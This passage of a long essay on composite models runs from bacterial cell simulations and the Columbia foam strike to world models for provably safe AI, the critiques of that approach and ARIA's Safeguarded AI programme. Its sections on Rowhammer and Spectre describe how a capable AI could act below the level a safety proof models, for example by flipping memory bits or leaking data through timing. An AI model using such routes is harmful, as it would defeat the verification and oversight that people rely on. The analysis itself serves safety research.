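The most ambitious composite models in biology have informed experiments rather than treatments. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They divided the cell into 28 submodels, for processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and used whatever mathematics suited each. For each simulated second, the submodels started from the same shared values, ran independently, and then updated those values together. Engineers call this explicit coupling in the Jacobi order, and it carries the same risk that each part uses values that are one step old.

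The model correctly predicted whether the cell needs a given gene in 79% of cases. An earlier experiment had classed 382 of the bacterium's 482 protein-coding genes as essential, so calling every gene essential would also have been right about 79% of the time, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same genes. The model's wrong predictions were perhaps more useful. The team compared simulated growth with new measurements of bacteria that each had one gene disrupted. The mismatches suggested that the model had the wrong speeds for particular enzymes, and laboratory tests confirmed the corrections.

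A 2020 model of *E. coli* by Derek Macklin and colleagues applied the approach to a much larger organism. It used more than 19,000 parameter values from decades of research but covered only 43% of the genes whose function is well understood. Combining the data exposed contradictions hidden in the separate papers. The measured amounts and speeds of the machinery that makes RNA and protein were too low for a cell to double as fast as real cells do. Measured enzyme speeds were also incompatible with one another and with the cell's overall growth.

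Each measurement may have been sound under its own conditions, but a modeller who combines them still has to decide which ones to change, and a good fit afterwards doesn't show that the choice was right. The *E. coli* team had stronger evidence than a good fit, because it used the combined data to predict how long certain proteins last and then confirmed the predictions by experiment.

### The foam that hit *Columbia*

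On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a chain of models. One gave the speed and angle of the impact, another the depth of the damage, and others the heating and the strength of the structure on re-entry.

The damage model for the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles was Crater, a formula fitted to impact tests. The largest projectiles in those tests were about 3 cubic inches. In their own briefing, the engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, about 640 times as large.

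Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because it had overestimated damage in tests and ignored a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. For the leading edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, they extrapolated from tests with ice and judged that the foam probably would not break through. They also asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request and treated the strike as a maintenance problem. *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. That July, investigators fired a piece of foam at a real leading-edge panel, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

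A conservative model protects people only if they act on its warnings. The engineers corrected Crater for a bias they had seen only in small impacts. The bias may well have been real there, but they had no evidence that it was the same at 640 times the size.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Question | Conditions compared with earlier tests | Data from the real object | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
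| Watts Bar 2 | When will the core become critical? | Close to those at Unit 1 | As-built design, later hourly records | Licensed methods, staged testing |
| First fracture challenge | When and where will the plate tear? | New shape, alloy probably unfamiliar to the teams | Test data from the same sheet | Not needed |
| Diabetes simulator | Is the software fit for a human trial? | Mostly covered, except low blood sugar | None from the individual patient | Supervised trial |
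| Heart model | Which tissue should doctors destroy? | Similar patients | MRI scan | Checks during the procedure |
| *Columbia* | Did the foam breach the wing? | Far outside them | Launch film, no view of the damage | None used |

The table omits the whole-cell models because no outside decision depended on them. Of the other cases, Watts Bar and *Columbia* contrast most sharply, and the main difference between them was how far the models had to extrapolate. Test data on the right material weren't enough by themselves, though. The fracture teams had measurements of steel from the same sheet and still mostly failed to predict the opening of the notch.

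A narrow question helps only if the model handles it well. VERA used the same joined programs for the same reactor but predicted the boron level accurately and the swings in power badly, so a good record on one output is weak evidence about another.

Data from the object being modelled matter most when small differences between objects change the outcome, as the misplaced holes did. The engineers would have learned more from photographs of *Columbia*'s wing than from any refinement of Crater. A fallback limits the harm from a wrong prediction but does not make the prediction more accurate. It also makes the model's contribution harder to judge, because licensed methods, doctors or further trials may catch errors without anyone attributing them to the model.

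These cases can't establish how often composite models fail. Developers wrote most of the favourable accounts, whereas *Columbia* became famous because it ended in disaster. Even if Watts Bar, the diabetes simulator and the heart trial were a random sample and all three had been flawless, the results would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

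## Which levels of description must a world model for AI safety contain?

The composite models in the previous section were used to answer narrow questions, such as when a reactor core would become critical. The world model in a safety proof has to cover every effect of an AI system that matters to the safety specification, and those effects may pass through steel, computer chips and people. Nobody can describe all of these atom by atom, so designers must choose which levels of description to include and what to assume about the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues say the right amount of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the AI.

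### From no model to verified physics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks approaches to world modelling from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, not by physical scale.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
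| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the proof holds in every possible world |

Engineers already build world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach could reach Level 4 or 5. For systems as complex as the world economy, they suggest having language models write causal models as programs. The result would reach Level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audited it.

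The most ambitious route to Level 4, the nested physical models described in the first section, relies on the claim that today's best physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to current AI systems. The specification would also have to forbid the AI from taking the system outside those domains. The joins between levels are probably a weaker point than the accuracy of the fundamental laws, because each join needs its own proof, and even for a thin gas of hard spheres the best theorem gives no usable error bound.

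### How the specification sets the level of detail

A world model has to be detailed enough to express the specification, so changing the specification's wording can change which sciences the model must cover. Dalrymple and colleagues give two examples involving machines that make DNA. In the first, the machine must be provably unable to make certain pathogens. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the model needs to cover only the sequences and the machine. In the second, an AI must reject any sequence that could help produce something harmful to human health. That model has to include the relationship between molecular structure and disease, which biologists only partly understand.

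A coarser specification can also avoid a concept that nobody can define mathematically. Engineers can't formally specify what makes an image show a pedestrian, but they can require a car to keep its distance from pedestrians. The proof still has to account for the car's cameras failing to detect a pedestrian.

The paper allows one world model to mix Levels, for example with very strong guarantees for sensors and weaker ones for social effects. The model represents people by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the AI is safe for every behaviour in the set. The verifier doesn't need to predict what anyone will do, but a set large enough to be sound may be too large to be useful. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian might run in any direction at 5 metres per second. The verifier could allow that speed only where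 nobody is within 10 metres of the car's path, which excludes most city streets. If the model instead assumes that pedestrians stay on the pavement, the car can drive normally, but the proof no longer applies when someone runs out.

An AI that talks to people is harder to model, because nothing like a speed limit restricts what a person might do after reading a message. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's contributing authors, defended the approach in an online post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, and whether the proposal amounted to not building AI systems able to exploit it. A set of every possible human reaction would include someone doing something terrible after harmless advice, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every message.

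### What a proof about software leaves out

Computer hardware shows why it is hard to choose the right levels in advance. A proof about a program usually assumes that memory keeps each value until the program changes it. Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. In many chips, reading one row rapidly and repeatedly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets an attacker change data they have no permission to access. The proof is still mathematically correct, but its assumption about memory is false for these chips.

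Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, shows how a model can miss a danger because it lacks a variable, even if its rules are correct. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it cancels the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out secret data from these traces by timing later operations. The program's outputs may all be correct, so a model that describes only the outputs and not their timing can't represent the leak.

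In both cases, engineers took the lower level for granted because it worked in ordinary use. Ordinary programs rarely read memory in the pattern that flips bits, but an attacker deliberately looks for that pattern, and a capable AI might do the same. A long record of reliable operation is therefore weak evidence that the lower level will withstand a deliberate search for failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. As a remedy, they cite a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to build systems up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. Each component would also follow a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. The proofs would then need fewer, lower-level assumptions, but they would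 still depend on the physical model of the chip.

### A test for including a level

Dalrymple and colleagues give no general rule for choosing levels. The following rule is inferred from the hardware attacks and is not an established standard. A world model needs a level of description if the specification refers to variables at that level, if a process at that level can change a safety-relevant quantity before the guarantee expires, or if the AI can act at that level to cause such a change. The last condition covers events that almost never happen unless someone tries to cause them.

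For example, an AI that runs a reactor's cooling might have a specification that the stress in the vessel wall must stay below what the steel can bear.

| Level | Guarantee for one day | Guarantee for 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stress and temperature in the wall | Include; the specification refers to stress | Include |
| Atomic damage to the steel | A proven minimum strength is enough | Include; the steel weakens |
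| Memory cells in the control computer | Include if the AI can choose what the computer runs | The same |
| Operators who read the AI's messages | Include; they may act within minutes | Include |
| Climate, which warms the river that supplies the cooling water | A safe upper limit on today's water temperature is enough | Include |

A world model can include a level without simulating it if there is a proven limit on that level's effects, such as a guarantee that no pattern of memory use can flip a bit.

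The test has a serious weakness: applying it requires knowing how the levels affect one another. Before researchers discovered Rowhammer, a careful engineer could have applied the test and left out the charge in neighbouring memory cells. The test can help organise known dependencies, but it can't show that the list is complete. It also becomes very demanding for an AI with internet access, which can act on millions of computers that the modeller has never examined. A harmless-looking sequence of requests might trigger an unknown fault in one of them.

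### The smallest model an AI could not tell from the world

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small a simulated world can be if it is used to test AI systems. They start from the philosophical puzzle of a brain in a vat, which can't tell that a computer supplies its sensations. An AI likewise meets the world only through its inputs and outputs, so the simulation only has to produce the right probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions. They call this relationship between actions and outcomes the interface. A simulation for a simple robot can therefore leave out the quantum mechanics of the whole planet.

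To find a small model, Rosas and colleagues group together all past histories that give the same probabilities for the future, whatever the AI does next. Suppose a button turns on a light at every third press. Even after 1,000 presses, all that matters is how many presses have passed since the light last came on, so three states are enough. They prove that this grouping gives the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past. Merging equivalent states reduces any other model of that kind to this one.

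Even smaller models are sometimes possible if the modeller accepts negative "probabilities". Such a model still gives correct probabilities for the outcomes, but its internal states no longer describe anything that could happen, so nobody can simulate a path through them, and an auditor would learn little from the model. Other models can run backwards from a bad outcome to its causes, but only under restrictive conditions. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose.

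The main difficulty for a safety proof is that harm may never affect the AI's inputs. If a cleaning robot can't smell the fumes it releases, a world where the residents fall ill may look the same to it as one where they stay well. A model reduced to what the robot can detect would merge the two. The modeller would have to add the residents' health to the list of outcomes before reducing the model, so the specification again determines what the model must keep.

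The brain-in-a-vat picture also assumes that the modeller knows every input and output. An AI that can flip bits in its own computer or read secrets from timing has inputs or outputs that the modelled interface leaves out.

### Does complexity defeat the whole idea?

A common objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for an adequate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. With an error chance ε of one in a million per step, their formula from the first section, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a guarantee of only 37% over n = 1,000,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes that many steps in about 28 hours.

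Raising the guarantee to 99% for the same period would require ε to be about one in 100 million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take some 300 million steps without an error, or nearly a year at ten steps a second. The formula also assumes that, if the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is below ε. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the worst-case chance of no errors over n steps is 1 − nε, which is zero in the earlier example.

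The paper suggests verifying the AI for a limited time and then checking it again. For one hour, the same ε gives a guarantee of 96.5%. Over 28 consecutive hours, the guarantee falls back to about 37%, unless the checks reveal errors in the model or the system can stop safely. Shorter periods make the proof easier and allow time for correction, but they don't make the model more accurate.

The paper also replies that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument has some force, since chaos limits an AI's forecasts as well as a verifier's. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a sound model has to cover every plan that might work. The attacker can also adjust its plan as events unfold, and its knowledge may be encoded in a neural network in a form that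 no verifier can use.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can inspect and challenge the assumptions. They also argue that if no model is accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can ensure it either. Even if so, other methods might still reduce the risk. For example, the staged start of the Watts Bar reactor limited the harm that a wrong prediction could do, without a proof that the prediction was right.

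### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strongest case for proofs. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. People wouldn't have to understand the AI or find the proof themselves, because another AI could search for it. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof.

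Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that the hard part is representing the world in symbols. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, with far more data about that body than anyone can collect. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about DNA screening in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that biologists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

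Dickson also describes the defenders as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the 2024 paper, whose specifications may include probabilities of harm. The reply is correct, and it answers the objection that the paper demands certainty. But the modelling problem remains, because a sound upper limit on the probability that a virus is dangerous still requires a model of how it could cause harm.

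Omohundro answers that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He gives the example of bridges, which are very reliable because their designers follow tested rules. Better theory seems to have helped. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with later failure rates of under 0.4% per decade. But another participant in the discussion objected that these rules work for builders who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this is why stronger proofs are necessary.

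The safety guarantee is conditional on the world model, and monitoring the AI checks whether that condition still holds. One comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooks this when it calls monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The same comment calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible, and the defenders have not yet refuted this with an example that involves people or biology.

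Researchers agree much more about software. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying it, although Hatfield-Dodds doesn't regard verification as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Programs are designed to follow exact rules, so a model of a program can be complete in a way that a model of a person can't, at least while the hardware follows those rules.

### ARIA's change of direction

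The largest test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme, has also moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it in 2024, with Dalrymple as director, to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and medicine. Its organisers hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs before anyone acts on them.

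In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the programme cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI. Ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead build better tools for those models to use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

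The programme's revised thesis, from May 2026, confirms the change. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains that £18 million meant for machine learning went to the tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She makes cybersecurity the initial focus. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified software, including the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even in a crewed helicopter. Proofs for larger systems have so far taken too much labour, and ARIA hopes AI will change that. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

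Neither document attributes the change to the critics' arguments. Still, a firewall needs far fewer levels of description than a patient or a city. Ammann plans to extend the work later to code verified against hardware models, which could cover some attacks like Rowhammer, and then to physical systems such as energy networks. The thesis also accepts one of Dickson's points as an open problem: how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them.

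Ammann writes that for scientific models in fields such as climate, epidemics and ecology, the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", which is a more modest aim. A consistency check tests whether the parts of a model contradict one another, not whether they match the world. It could have exposed the incompatible measurements in the *E. coli* model without new experiments. But if every part of a reactor model omitted corrosion, the parts would agree and the check would miss the omission.
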